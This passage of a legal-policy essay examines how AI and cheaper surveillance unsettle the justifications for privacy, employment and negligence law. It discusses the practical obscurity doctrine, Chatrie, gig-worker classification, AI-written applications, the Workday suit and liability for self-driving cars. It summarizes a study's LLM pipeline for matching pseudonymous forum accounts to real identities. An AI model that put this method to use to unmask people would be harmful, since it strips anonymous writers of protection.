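The Supreme Court dealt with an early version of this problem in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). The FBI keeps "rap sheets," which combine reports from local, state and federal agencies into one history of a person's arrests, charges, convictions and time in prison. According to Middle Tennessee State University, it had them on about 24 million people. A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press requested the Medico brothers' rap sheets under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public ask for federal records but exempts some to protect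 privacy. The Reporters Committee recounts that the FBI released two brothers' files when they died during the lawsuit, but refused to release the file of Charles Medico, the last one living.

The Court sided with the FBI, although anyone could in principle have found the same facts in police and court records. Schulz's *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* explains that the case introduced the idea of *practical obscurity*, which is that personal information in public records can be so hard to find that people have a privacy interest in keeping a compilation of it closed.

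This ruling fits the power justification better than the idea that a public fact is public in any form. It is weaker evidence against the consent justification, since nobody chooses to reveal an arrest. Lessig expected judges to refuse to turn friction into a right. Here they nearly did turn it into one, though under a statute that already had a privacy exemption. Their solution also depended on the FBI having the only convenient copy, because keeping a file closed protects nobody if a stranger can rebuild it from the scattered originals in a few minutes.

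### The price of following someone

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had tracked a suspect's car for 28 days with a GPS device. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in a concurring opinion that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." He gave no figures for what surveillance cost, but Bankston and Soltani calculated them in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014).

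"Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance" puts an FBI agent's time at $50 an hour, including benefits. Following a car secretly takes about five agents in five cars, or $275 an hour with running costs. A beeper, a radio transmitter hidden in the car, cuts this to two agents in one car. With a GPS device, nobody has to follow the car. Two agents spend an hour installing the device and another hour removing it, which costs $200, plus a $40 monthly fee.

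| Method | Total for 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars following secretly | $184,800 | $275.00 |
| One car following a beeper | $70,760 | $105.30 |
| GPS device | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone location from the cheapest carrier | $30 | $0.04 |

Bankston and Soltani proposed that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs at most a tenth as much as the old one. The Court had allowed a beeper in *United States v. Knotts* (1983), and using a beeper is less than three times cheaper than following someone with five cars. Five justices in *Jones* objected to long-term GPS tracking, which is almost 300 times cheaper than a beeper. The rule matches both outcomes, but Bankston and Soltani knew the outcomes when they chose the number, and they admit that it is somewhat arbitrary. The rule could also miss a gradual decline in cost, because they compare each technique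 only with the previous generation. Two successive ninefold drops would make tracking 81 times cheaper without triggering the rule.

Their figures leave out the cost of reviewing the information and using it in an investigation, which a person still had to do in 2014. Language models have since made much of that work cheap too.

### Identifying a writer from what she wrote

Many people post publicly online under invented names. A patient investigator could often identify them by combining details from different posts, such as a city and a former job. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do this in bulk. Earlier methods needed structured data, such as lists of film ratings, but the paper's method starts from ordinary posts.

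The method has four steps. First, a model reads everything an account has posted and writes a short profile of the person's work, education, places and interests. Another model then converts each profile into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar profiles get similar numbers, and a program finds the closest candidates. Next, a model reads the closest hundred and picks one or none, and a stronger model checks the choice. Finally, the stronger model rates its confidence, and the researchers discard matches below a threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer matches but fewer mistakes.

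In their main test, Lermen and colleagues collected 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, then tried to find each person's account among about 89,000. With the threshold set so that 99 percent of reported matches were correct, the full method found 45.1 percent of the accounts. It found 4.4 percent without its last two steps, and an adapted older method found 0.1 percent. Most of the gain therefore came from having a model read and compare the candidates, a task that used to need an investigator's judgment.

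The researchers also gave the task to an agent, a language model that can search the web and choose its own next steps. From profiles of 338 Hacker News users, again without direct identifiers, it correctly named 226, and about 90 percent of its guesses were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers estimate that the same work could take a person hours. At Bankston and Soltani's rate, three hours of an FBI agent's time would cost $150, well over ten times as much, although Bankston and Soltani proposed their rule only for tracking locations.

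The tests probably make identification look easier than it usually is, because someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn is not trying to hide. People who reveal little are also much harder to find. The researchers matched Reddit users across two sets of posts by the films they discussed. At 90 percent precision, they found 3.1 percent of users whose two sets had one film in common and 48.1 percent of those with ten or more. In a smaller experiment, the agent tried to identify scientists from interviews that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The researchers checked by hand and judged that it had identified 9 of the 33 scientists who discussed their past research. That result is less certain, but these interviews had been edited to protect real people.

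Lermen and colleagues conclude that practical obscurity no longer protects people who post under pseudonyms. Their evidence is strongest for people who post often and mention their work. They also note that the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would, so the main change is in the cost of identifying someone.

Face recognition has a similar effect on people in public places. A program turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and looks for the closest match among named photographs. Anyone who walks down a street shows her face to everybody there, so the consent justification gives little reason to object if one of them takes a picture. She used to be anonymous because few of those people knew her, but a program with a large enough collection of named photographs can now identify her without her revealing anything more.

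### Carpenter, Chatrie and the phone in everyone's pocket

The third-party doctrine is the clearest legal form of the consent justification. In *United States v. Miller* (1976) and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that people who give information to a bank or a telephone company take the risk that the company will pass it on to the police. The police therefore didn't need a warrant for bank records or lists of dialed numbers.

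*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception. Police investigating robberies had obtained seven days of records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had connected to. The Court called this a search for two reasons. The records were far more revealing than a list of dialed numbers, and the suspect had not really "shared" them, since a person can hardly live in modern society without a phone. The first reason concerns power, while the second accepts that consent matters but denies that he gave it. Because both reasons favored the suspect, the Court did not have to choose between them.

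*Chatrie*, decided on June 29, 2026, made it harder to avoid choosing between the two justifications, because users had to switch on Location History, the Google service that recorded their positions. The warrant covered phones within 150 meters of a robbed credit union in Virginia. Google gave the police data without names on 19 users, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

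Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the nine Supreme Court justices, found that everything *Carpenter* had relied on applied at least as well to Google's records, which located a phone to within about 20 meters roughly 720 times a day, compared with 101 for Carpenter's phone. The government argued that two hours of movements reveal little. Kagan answered that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that because the database recorded everything, police could choose afterward which two hours to examine. She called it "a virtual panopticon." This is the power justification, since it concerns what the police could look up as well as what they took.

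She also responded to the government's argument about consent. Google repeatedly prompted people to turn on Location History and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it, but did not tell them in the prompt how often the service would record their position. She argued more broadly that nearly everything on a smartphone, including sending an email, requires some such choice. If each choice gave up a person's privacy, very little on a phone would stay private. That argument would protect even a user who had read every notice and gladly turned the service on. The majority therefore relied mainly on power, although it never rejected consent as a justification.

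Alito's dissent relied mainly on consent. Chatrie had turned on an optional service that most account holders did not use, because he wanted its features. Google told users that it might share their data with law enforcement. Alito thought Chatrie had taken the same risk as the bank customer in *Miller*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in a one-paragraph dissent, accepted *Carpenter* but found no reasonable expectation of privacy in public movements that Chatrie had "voluntarily disclosed to Google."

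Alito also argued that the police had gained little power, since two hours of phone locations around a credit union reveal much less about someone than a week of them. This is consistent with *Jones*, where he had objected only to long tracking. His best point was that card payments can show that someone visited a psychiatrist or gave money to a church, and cards are almost as hard to live without as phones, yet *Miller* still lets police see bank records without a warrant. Kagan gave no convincing reason for treating bank records and phone locations differently. But a judge who accepted the power justification could fix the inconsistency by protecting bank records too, so Alito's point counts more against keeping *Miller* than against protecting phone locations.

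The Court left the warrant's validity to the Court of Appeals, which would consider whether each stage of the search was specific enough and supported by probable cause, and whether prosecutors could use the evidence anyway because the police had acted in good faith. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held the later stages unlawful. She pointed out that officers had first asked for more data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Alito asked what would now happen to purchase histories and Google searches, and the majority did not answer.

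*Chatrie* concerns databases of phone locations, but it is relevant to AI because of how the majority treated falling costs. It does not decide whether police need a warrant to have a language model identify an anonymous writer from public posts. Google has moved Location History onto users' own devices and can no longer answer warrants for that data, which led Alito to complain that the Court was ruling on an obsolete procedure.

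### Restoring the balance

The legal scholar Orin Kerr argues in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011) that courts have responded to new technology this way for generations. Judges tighten the rules on police when a new tool makes evidence much easier to get, and loosen them when one makes it much harder. He compares judges to drivers who keep a constant speed by pressing the pedal uphill and easing off downhill. For example, police need a warrant to search a house but not a car, and he says cars get weaker protection because they helped criminals.

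On the consent view, only the conduct of the person being watched matters. A driver on a public road reveals the same thing to a tailing officer and to a GPS device, so the law should treat both the same way. On Kerr's view, the driver can gain protection just because the police have become more powerful. Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment* quotes him as saying, after *Carpenter* and an earlier ruling on phone searches, that equilibrium-adjustment is "now the Supreme Court's adopted methodology." *Chatrie* seems to confirm this, since Kagan cited the Court's aim of preserving the degree of privacy that existed when the Fourth Amendment was adopted.

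Yet Kerr sided with the government in *Chatrie* (*Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, 2026). He has also used his theory to defend the third-party doctrine, as Bankston and Soltani note with some doubt. He argues that a phone call can replace a trip that police could have watched from the street, so criminals would gain if their call records were private too. People who agree that courts should restore the old balance can therefore disagree about which way technology has shifted it.

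Judges can also disagree about which earlier balance to restore. Kerr writes in *Defending Equilibrium-Adjustment* that they need not go back to 1791 and may compare the present with any time before the change in question. Starting from 1791 rather than 2015 could produce a very different amount of protection. In *An Original Take on Originalism*, the criminal law scholar Christopher Slobogin (2011) objects that equilibrium-adjustment does not easily explain many of the Court's cases and does not help with the hardest current ones. The theory does predict fairly well that judges will react when surveillance suddenly becomes cheap, but it is less useful for predicting how far they will go.

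Kerr also advised the Court to wait until a technology has settled before ruling on it, because early rulings are often mistaken. That advice is reasonable for a tool like the GPS tracker, whose abilities changed slowly. It is harder to follow with language models, which may never settle for long enough, and people lose their obscurity while the judges wait.

### An employer looks for an anonymous account

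A woman applies for a job under her own name. For years she has written on a public forum under an invented name about her chronic illness and her arguments with former managers. The employer's agent reads her application, searches the forum and reports which account is probably hers. As in the LinkedIn test by Lermen and colleagues, the search starts with a name and looks for the matching account. *Chatrie* would not decide this case, because the Fourth Amendment restrains the government but not private employers.

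The usual consent argument allows this search because she chose to publish every post, including the details that identify her. A defender of consent could object that she posted under a false name, which shows she did not agree to be identified. But this objection would also forbid a human investigator from making the same connection, however slowly, so it isn't specific to AI.

The agent and the investigator differ under the power justification. When an investigator's time was expensive, an employer might look into a candidate for chief executive but not into 500 applicants for a warehouse job. At $4 each, the agent could check all 500 for $2,000. Every applicant would then have to assume that employers could read whatever she had written under any name, and it would be sensible for her to stop writing about illness or bad managers.

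Changing the example separates the two justifications more cleanly. Suppose the application form asks for permission to look for accounts under other names and explains exactly how the agent works, and the woman signs. The objection about her withheld name no longer applies, so the consent justification allows the search, at least if signing was a real choice. The power justification still forbids it, because the employer learns just as much about just as many people. Anyone whose verdict changes because of the signature cares mainly about consent.

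Mistakes complicate the consent argument. In the LinkedIn test every person had an account to find, but many job applicants would have none. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the share of reported matches that are correct:

precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)N)

π is the share of applicants who have an account in the pool. Of those applicants, the agent matches a share T to the right account and a share W to the wrong one. It also matches a share N of the applicants without an account to someone else's. Suppose, using invented values, that T is 45 percent, W is 0.5 percent and N is 1 percent. If all the applicants have accounts, about 99 percent of the matches are right. If only one in 20 does, about 70 percent are right. In that second case, the agent would link about 32 of 1,000 applicants to an account, and almost ten of those 32 would be blamed for a stranger's posts.

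An employer could raise the threshold to avoid most of these errors. In one of the Reddit tests, where only one person in 10,000 had a match to find, the method still found about 9 percent of the matches at 90 percent precision. But an employer with plenty of applicants has little reason to be careful, since it loses almost nothing by rejecting the wrong person, and she is unlikely to find out why she was rejected. Her own choices cannot justify the rejection, because she never wrote the posts.

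The remedies differ too. If the wrong is a lack of consent, a law could require employers to ask first and to show applicants what the agent found. If the wrong is the employer's new power, asking first would achieve little, because people who need work will agree. A legislature would have to ban employers from running such searches or using the results. It could not rely on the model's developer to block the task, because Lermen and colleagues found that the task's separate steps look much like ordinary requests to summarize, search and compare.

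## Labor: control, dependence and the effort behind an application

Employers also use software to manage the people they hire, whose rights depend heavily on whether the law classifies them as employees or as independent contractors (people in business for themselves). In the United States, the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 requires employers to pay a minimum wage and overtime to employees, but not to independent contractors.

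### Who counts as an employee

Under the *control* justification, a firm that directs people's work should answer for their working conditions. Under the *dependence* justification, the law should protect people who rely on one payer, because they can't afford to turn down bad terms. Both justifications protected a factory worker. Her employer had to pay a foreman to watch her, which was worth doing only for people who came in every day and so lived on their factory wages. The two justifications were linked because the firm that paid the wage also supervised the work.

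The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, defines *algorithmic management* as using software to automate managers' tasks, such as assigning, monitoring and evaluating work, according to MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026). *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes how companies like Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire workers, set their pay and fire them. The practice began in food delivery and ride-hailing and has spread to cleaning, care work and translation.

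The table shows which workers each justification would protect.

| Worker | Control | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| An assembly-line worker under a foreman | Protected | Protected |
| A plumber with 40 customers who sets her own prices | Not protected | Not protected |
| A translator who gets all her work from one app, which sets the price but not how she works | Not protected | Protected |
| A salaried teacher who delivers meals two evenings a month on routes that an app chooses and times | Protected | Not protected |

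The translator has no supervisor, but if the app cuts its prices, she has to accept the cut or lose her income. The app monitors the teacher more closely than most foremen could, but he could delete it tomorrow and still pay his rent.

Much of the argument about such workers concerns what counts as control. Instead of giving orders, a company can program its app to send fewer jobs to people with low ratings. This works mainly on people who need the money, so the translator will do a lot to keep her rating up, while the teacher may not care about his. If judges count this as control, they bring the two justifications closer together, much as Gorsuch did with property and privacy when he called phone records property.

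Control and dependence gave different answers about who was an employee long before there were apps. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026) reviews the older cases. In *Bartels v. Birmingham* (1947), a dance hall's contract gave it the right to control a band leader, but the Supreme Court held that this did not make him its employee. The Court explained that employees are people who depend on a business "as a matter of economic reality." In *Goldberg v. Whitaker House Cooperative* (1961), the Court found that people working at home were employees because they made what an organization wanted for the pay it dictated.

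Congress rejected the dependence test for the laws on unions and Social Security and restored the older common-law test, which is based mainly on control. It did not do the same for the Fair Labor Standards Act, so American law has used both justifications, for different purposes, since the 1940s. Lawyers could treat band leaders and homeworkers as unusual cases, but that is harder with app workers, who number about 43 million in the European Union according to Simet and Bacciarelli.

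### How American and European law choose

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Final Rule* (2026), announced on November 19, will replace the current American test. It classifies a worker by whether she depends economically on a firm or is in business for herself. This resembles the dependence justification, but her earnings and any other income don't count, according to a law firm's analysis reported in WisBusiness' *New federal rule reduces ambiguity for worker classification* (2026). The 2024 regulation, which remains on the books until the new rule takes effect on January 22, 2027, excludes the same facts, according to its text on eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. The teacher's salary and the translator's lack of one are therefore irrelevant, although they largely determine which of the two can refuse a bad offer.

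The new rule gives the most weight to two "core" factors, the firm's control over the work and the worker's opportunity for profit or loss. These can conflict for an ordinary courier. She chooses her own hours and may work for rival apps, which suggests she is a contractor. But she can earn more only by working longer or faster, which the rule treats as typical of an employee. Her status might then depend on lesser factors, such as her skill and the permanence of the relationship.

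Gig companies will probably benefit overall. Bloomberg Government's *Labor Department Seeks to Expand Gig Worker Status Rules* (2026) reported that the proposal would make it easier for these companies to classify workers as contractors. In 2024, under the previous administration, the U.S. Department of Labor criticized the 2021 rule on which the proposal is modeled, objecting that its two core factors narrowed the test and that it barred anyone from asking whether the work was central to the firm's business. The proposal would not change state law, including stricter tests such as California's.

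The EU's Platform Work Directive relies more openly on control. When the facts indicate control and direction, it presumes that a person working through a platform is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Platform Work Directive including regulation of employment status*. *A window of opportunity at risk* explains that earlier drafts listed specific signs of control, but the final text leaves these to the member states. Wolters Kluwer's *Implementing the Presumption of Employment of the Platform Work Directive* criticizes the relevant article for giving no useful instructions on what the presumption should contain. The translator's dependence alone would not trigger the presumption, and she could be an employee in one country and self-employed in the next, depending on whether national law treats setting prices as control.

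The directive also regulates the software directly. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that workers gain the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions. Most of these rights extend to people who really are self-employed. Lawmakers can therefore address the two justifications with separate rules instead of one label. They can require any firm that manages people by software to explain its decisions, and guarantee a minimum income to people who depend on one payer.

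National laws were due on December 2, 2026, but only four of the 27 member states met the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. Germany was not one of them. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) argue in *Employees without Employers* that subcontracting is a particular problem in German food delivery. One company can then pay the rider while another company's app directs the work.

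The control justification would make the platform responsible for that rider's conditions. The dependence justification is less definite, because the rider depends on the subcontractor for a wage and the subcontractor depends on the platform for business. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, has suggested requiring platforms to employ their riders directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher support the idea. Such a law would restore the linking fact, so nobody would have to choose between the justifications.

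### Writing one's own application

Most employers expect applicants to write their own applications. An employer learns from a cover letter what the applicant has done and how she would approach the job. Writing it also takes effort, which suggests that she wants this particular job and would be good at it. Under the *information* justification, she may use a language model as long as the letter is accurate and relevant. Under the *effort* justification she may not, because a letter that took her no effort is no evidence of interest or ability. Before language models, the two justifications rarely led to different answers. An applicant who sent a letter full of detail about one job had nearly always spent time on it, although a few hired a writer or asked a friend.

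Economists call the effort a *signal*, following work by Michael Spence in 1973. Suppose a tailored letter raises an applicant's expected earnings by b. Writing one costs an able applicant c₁ in time and trouble, and costs a less able applicant c₂, which is higher because she finds the job harder to understand. If c₁ < b < c₂ (say, $2, $5 and $8), only the able applicant writes the letter, so an employer can tell the two apart without learning anything from its content. If a language model reduces both costs to ten cents, both applicants send a tailored letter and the employer can no longer tell them apart.

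Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this with data from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. Their sample covers about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers. They split the sample at November 30, 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

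To measure how well each proposal fitted its job, the researchers had a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, score it from 0 to 2 on nine questions. Five asked about tailoring, such as whether the worker had clearly read the post, and four about general quality, such as clear English. A proposal scored zero on tailoring if it nearly duplicated another by the same worker. On a small subset, the model's scores differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other. The researchers measured effort by the time between a worker's first click on the job post and her application, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

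Before ChatGPT, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances as much as cutting her price by $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value high scores, because workers with higher scores tended to put in more effort, and those who put in more effort were more likely to complete the job successfully. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply, and a high score no longer predicted success among the workers they hired. Freelancer.com introduced an AI writing tool in April 2023, and among proposals written with it, higher scores were associated with less effort. The average number of applications per job also rose from 29 to 63.

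These results suggest that employers had valued the letters mainly for the effort behind them. If they had wanted only a relevant, well-written account of how someone would do the job, they should have kept valuing it when a model wrote it. But Freelancer.com's tool writes from the job description and the worker's profile, so a polished proposal may contain little new information about the worker. That could also explain the results, because the letters would then have become less useful under the information justification too.

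Galdin and Silbert also used a mathematical model of the pre-ChatGPT market to simulate what would happen if proposals carried no signal. Employers in the simulation hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. More able workers tended to have higher costs, so they did worse when employers had little to compare except prices. Reputation and other visible characteristics were a poor substitute for informative proposals, since they explained only about 3 percent of the variation in ability.

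Average wages in the simulation fell by 5 percent, but employers came out slightly ahead because paying less slightly more than made up for hiring less able people. In this market, the effort of applying seems to have protected able applicants, although people usually justify it as a help to employers.

The 19 and 14 percent changes are model estimates, not observations from a real market. They depend on inferring ability from workers' prices and effort, assuming that effort is easier for more able workers, and removing the signal completely. The jobs were also small, and the proposals averaged about 90 words before ChatGPT. A firm that interviews candidates for a permanent position has other ways to judge them and would probably lose less.

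Writing a good application letter unaided used to show both interest and ability. Now that machines can write the letters, what an employer should do depends on what it wanted from them. If it wanted information, it can accept machine-written letters and check the facts in them. Limiting how many jobs each person may apply for would show interest, because applying would again mean giving something up, but it would reveal little about ability. A supervised test would show ability better.

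### Two ideas of discrimination

The rule against discrimination in hiring is a useful contrast because its justifications conflicted decades before employers used AI. Under the *classification* justification, employers should not sort people by race, sex or another protected characteristic. Under the *disadvantage* justification, they should not entrench the low position of a group that is already worse off. Both forbid employers to turn away all Black applicants. The classification justification also forbids affirmative action that gives Black applicants some preference to make up for past exclusion, but the disadvantage justification may allow it.

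Neutral requirements can produce the opposite disagreement. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a power company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black than white applicants, and the company had not shown that they measured ability to do the work. The Supreme Court held them illegal even without intent to discriminate. Lawyers call this harm *disparate impact*, and Congress wrote the ban on it into the employment statute in 1991.

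Federal policy has since moved toward the classification justification. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious college admissions. In April 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and rejected applicants can still sue.

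In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, a prominent suit of this kind, Derek Mobley and other applicants allege that Workday's hiring software discriminated against them by race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the three disputed features. One compares résumés with job postings, another measures how well an application matches an opening, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge."

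In May 2025, the court provisionally let applicants sue together over age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have joined. In 2026, a judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). On November 10, Workday asked Judge Rita Lin to break up the age group and to reject nationwide classes for the other claims. It argued that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the age group. The hearing on that group is set for March 9, 2027, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

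We can check whether AI causes a disagreement like this one by describing the same case without AI. Suppose recruiters ranked résumés by hand, using a checklist that never mentioned age but favored recent graduates. They would put older applicants at a disadvantage without classifying anyone by age. The two justifications already lead to different verdicts, and replacing the recruiters with a program that uses the same checklist changes neither. With cover letters, however, removing language models means that a tailored letter takes effort again, so the information and effort justifications go back to agreeing in nearly every case.

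AI could still make the old disagreement about discrimination matter more. An older applicant at the bottom of one recruiter's list could try an employer with a different checklist. More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's software, and if it ranked applicants the same way for all of them, she might be at the bottom of every list. Workday disputes this, telling the court that two different companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides how to set them up. If that is right, the software may do less to spread one bias across many employers, and the applicants have less in common as a group.

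Software also makes it harder to say what counts as classifying. A program that never receives an applicant's age may in effect infer it from a graduation date. A developer who wants to check whether the program disadvantages older people needs to know which applicants are older. A supporter of the classification justification could accept this use of age, since measuring a gap treats nobody differently. Adding points to older applicants' scores to close the gap would treat people differently by age, which would revive the argument over affirmative action.

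Some states have focused on who is responsible. Mills reports that a Connecticut law, in force since October 1, 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims. A judge may still have to decide whether a ranking that ignores age but disadvantages older applicants is discrimination.

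## Tort: blaming a wrongdoer and preventing accidents

Workday argues in its defense that its customers made the decisions the applicants object to. Companies make similar arguments after a death or injury involving AI. Lawsuits over these harms usually fall under *tort* law, which lets people sue those who have harmed them.

Most accident claims rest on *negligence*. The injured person must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would, and so caused her loss. Doing one's honest best is no defense. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English court held a man liable when his haystack caught fire and burned his neighbor's cottages, although he said he had used his best judgment.

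### Why the careless pay

Under the *corrective justice* justification, someone who wrongs another person owes it to that person to repair the loss. In *The Idea of Private Law* (1995), the legal philosopher Ernest Weinrib treats negligence as a relation between the person who did wrong and the person who suffered it, and denies that any wider social goal explains it. Jules Coleman's *Risks and Wrongs* (1992) also centers on the wrongdoer's duty to repair, though Coleman allows that a community may deal with accident losses another way.

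Under the *deterrence* justification, liability should make people take the precautions that are worth their cost. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after an unattended barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L the loss if that accident happens. Leaving out the precaution is a breach if B < P × L. Hand thought the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours. The law and economics scholar Richard Posner examined about 1,500 American appeals decisions from 1875 to 1905 for *A Theory of Negligence* (1972), and argued that judges had broadly followed this test long before Hand stated it.

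Both justifications support holding an ordinary careless driver liable. Suppose watching the road on one trip takes a dollar's worth of effort, and reading her phone instead adds a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. If we value a life at $10 million, P × L is $10, which is more than the dollar of effort, so she should have watched the road. If she killed someone, his family would also say she had wronged him. The linking fact is that the careless person was both the one to blame and the one whom a threat of damages could persuade to take care.

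Lawyers knew of exceptions. An employer has to pay when its delivery driver carelessly hits someone, even if it chose and trained him well. Deterrence explains this easily, because the employer sets the schedules and has money to lose, while Weinrib has to argue that the employee's wrong counts as the firm's own. Near misses favor corrective justice. If two drivers read their phones at the wheel and only one hits somebody, only that one pays, although a system meant only to prevent accidents would penalize both. A defender of deterrence can reply that courts rarely learn of carelessness until it hurts someone, and that damages give victims a reason to sue. These exceptions are split more evenly between the two justifications than the older search cases, which mostly favored privacy over property.

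Many people would say, more simply, that liability exists because injured people need money. Under this *compensation* justification, it doesn't matter whether anyone was careless. New Zealand has had a public fund since 1974 that pays for accidental injuries regardless of fault, and its law bars most lawsuits over them. The table assumes no such fund exists and shows whether the driver or company should have to pay.

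| Case | Corrective justice | Deterrence | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver reading her phone hits a pedestrian | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| A driver reading her phone narrowly misses a pedestrian | Not liable | Liable | Not liable |
| A healthy driver has a stroke nobody could foresee and hits a pedestrian | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |
| A driving system hits someone an attentive person would have avoided, but the fix costs more than it saves | Liable | Not liable | Liable |
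| A driving system hits someone no human could have avoided, and a cheap fix was available | Disputed | Liable | Liable |

Supporters of compensation want injured people to be paid whether the fix was expensive or cheap. Their view gives the same result as corrective justice in the expensive case and as deterrence in the cheap one. They also want payment when nobody could have prevented the accident, which neither of the other two justifications supports.

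### A driving system that is safer than people

Suppose a company's driving system causes 20 deaths over a distance in which human drivers would cause 100. An attentive person would have avoided five of the 20 crashes, including one in which the software failed to recognize a man carrying a ladder across the road. Correcting the fault would save those five lives and cost $60 million. At $10 million per life, the expected loss (P × L) is $50 million. The burden of the correction (B) is greater, so the cost test finds no breach.

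The man's widow can answer that any licensed driver who hit her husband this way would have had to pay damages. The system drove worse than an attentive driver would have, so the company that put it on the road is liable.

Making the company pay would not have saved the widow's husband. A company that cared only about money would pay $50 million in damages rather than $60 million for a repair. It might also raise its fares, and some passengers would go back to driving themselves. The system saves 80 lives over this distance, so if 5 percent of the travel returned to human drivers, about four more people would die. A corrective-justice theorist can accept all of this, because she claims that the company owes the widow something regardless of how the payment affects road safety. A later section describes experiments that can test how many people agree with this claim.

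Attention takes a human driver little effort, so inattention is nearly always both blameworthy and wasteful. A company must instead provide attention through engineering, which can cost almost any amount. If this repair cost $100,000, the two justifications would agree again.

The scale of the business also affects the cost test. A company pays for a software repair once, however many cars use it. If its cars covered twice the distance, the same $60 million would save ten lives worth $100 million, and leaving the fault in place would be a breach. A smaller rival with identical software would not be negligent. A supporter of deterrence can accept this, since a repair does more good in a larger fleet, but it would be hard to explain to someone injured by the smaller company's car. The verdict would also be reversed if each life were valued at $13 million, because the original five lives would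 then be worth $65 million.

### What to compare the system with

The company would probably prefer to be compared with the average human record, since its system causes 80 fewer deaths. Neither justification supports that standard. A surgeon who has saved hundreds of patients still has to pay if she leaves a sponge inside one of them. The standard would also excuse the company if the repair cost only $1 million, although spending that much to save five people is plainly worthwhile. The comparison is more useful to a regulator deciding whether to allow the system on the road.

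An attentive human driver is a better standard for corrective justice, because other people on the road could always demand that much care from whoever was driving. But this standard becomes too lenient as machines improve. Suppose that in one of the other 15 crashes a child ran out in the dark. No person could have stopped in time, but the car's sensors had detected her, and a cheap change to the software would have made it brake. The car did as well as a careful human would have, but the company failed Hand's test. Corrective-justice theorists could disagree about whether the company owed the child only what a careful driver owed her, or wronged her by leaving out such an easy precaution.

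A rival's system can show that a precaution works and how much it costs, which is what a judge needs to apply Hand's formula. It is less suitable as the legal standard, because requiring every maker to match the best system on the market would make all the others liable, and if all the makers were equally lax, none would be liable. Hand dealt with the second problem in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather reports. Hardly any tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held the owner responsible, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device.

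A court could require at least the care an attentive human would take, plus any further precaution that is worth its cost. This would cover both the man with the ladder and the child. But the compromise would favor corrective justice, because the company would have to pay for the five deaths.

### The European directive

European law avoids part of this problem by holding manufacturers liable whether or not they were careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay when a defective product kills or injures someone, damages property or destroys private data. It counts software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that "a person is entitled to expect."

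Judges must consider all the circumstances, but the directive's list does not include the cost of making the product safer. In the driving example, a judge could well decide that the public is entitled to expect a car to avoid whatever an attentive driver would avoid. The company could not then use the $60 million as a defense. The directive also bars judges from finding a product defective solely because a better one exists, so a rival's safer car would not be enough to prove a defect.

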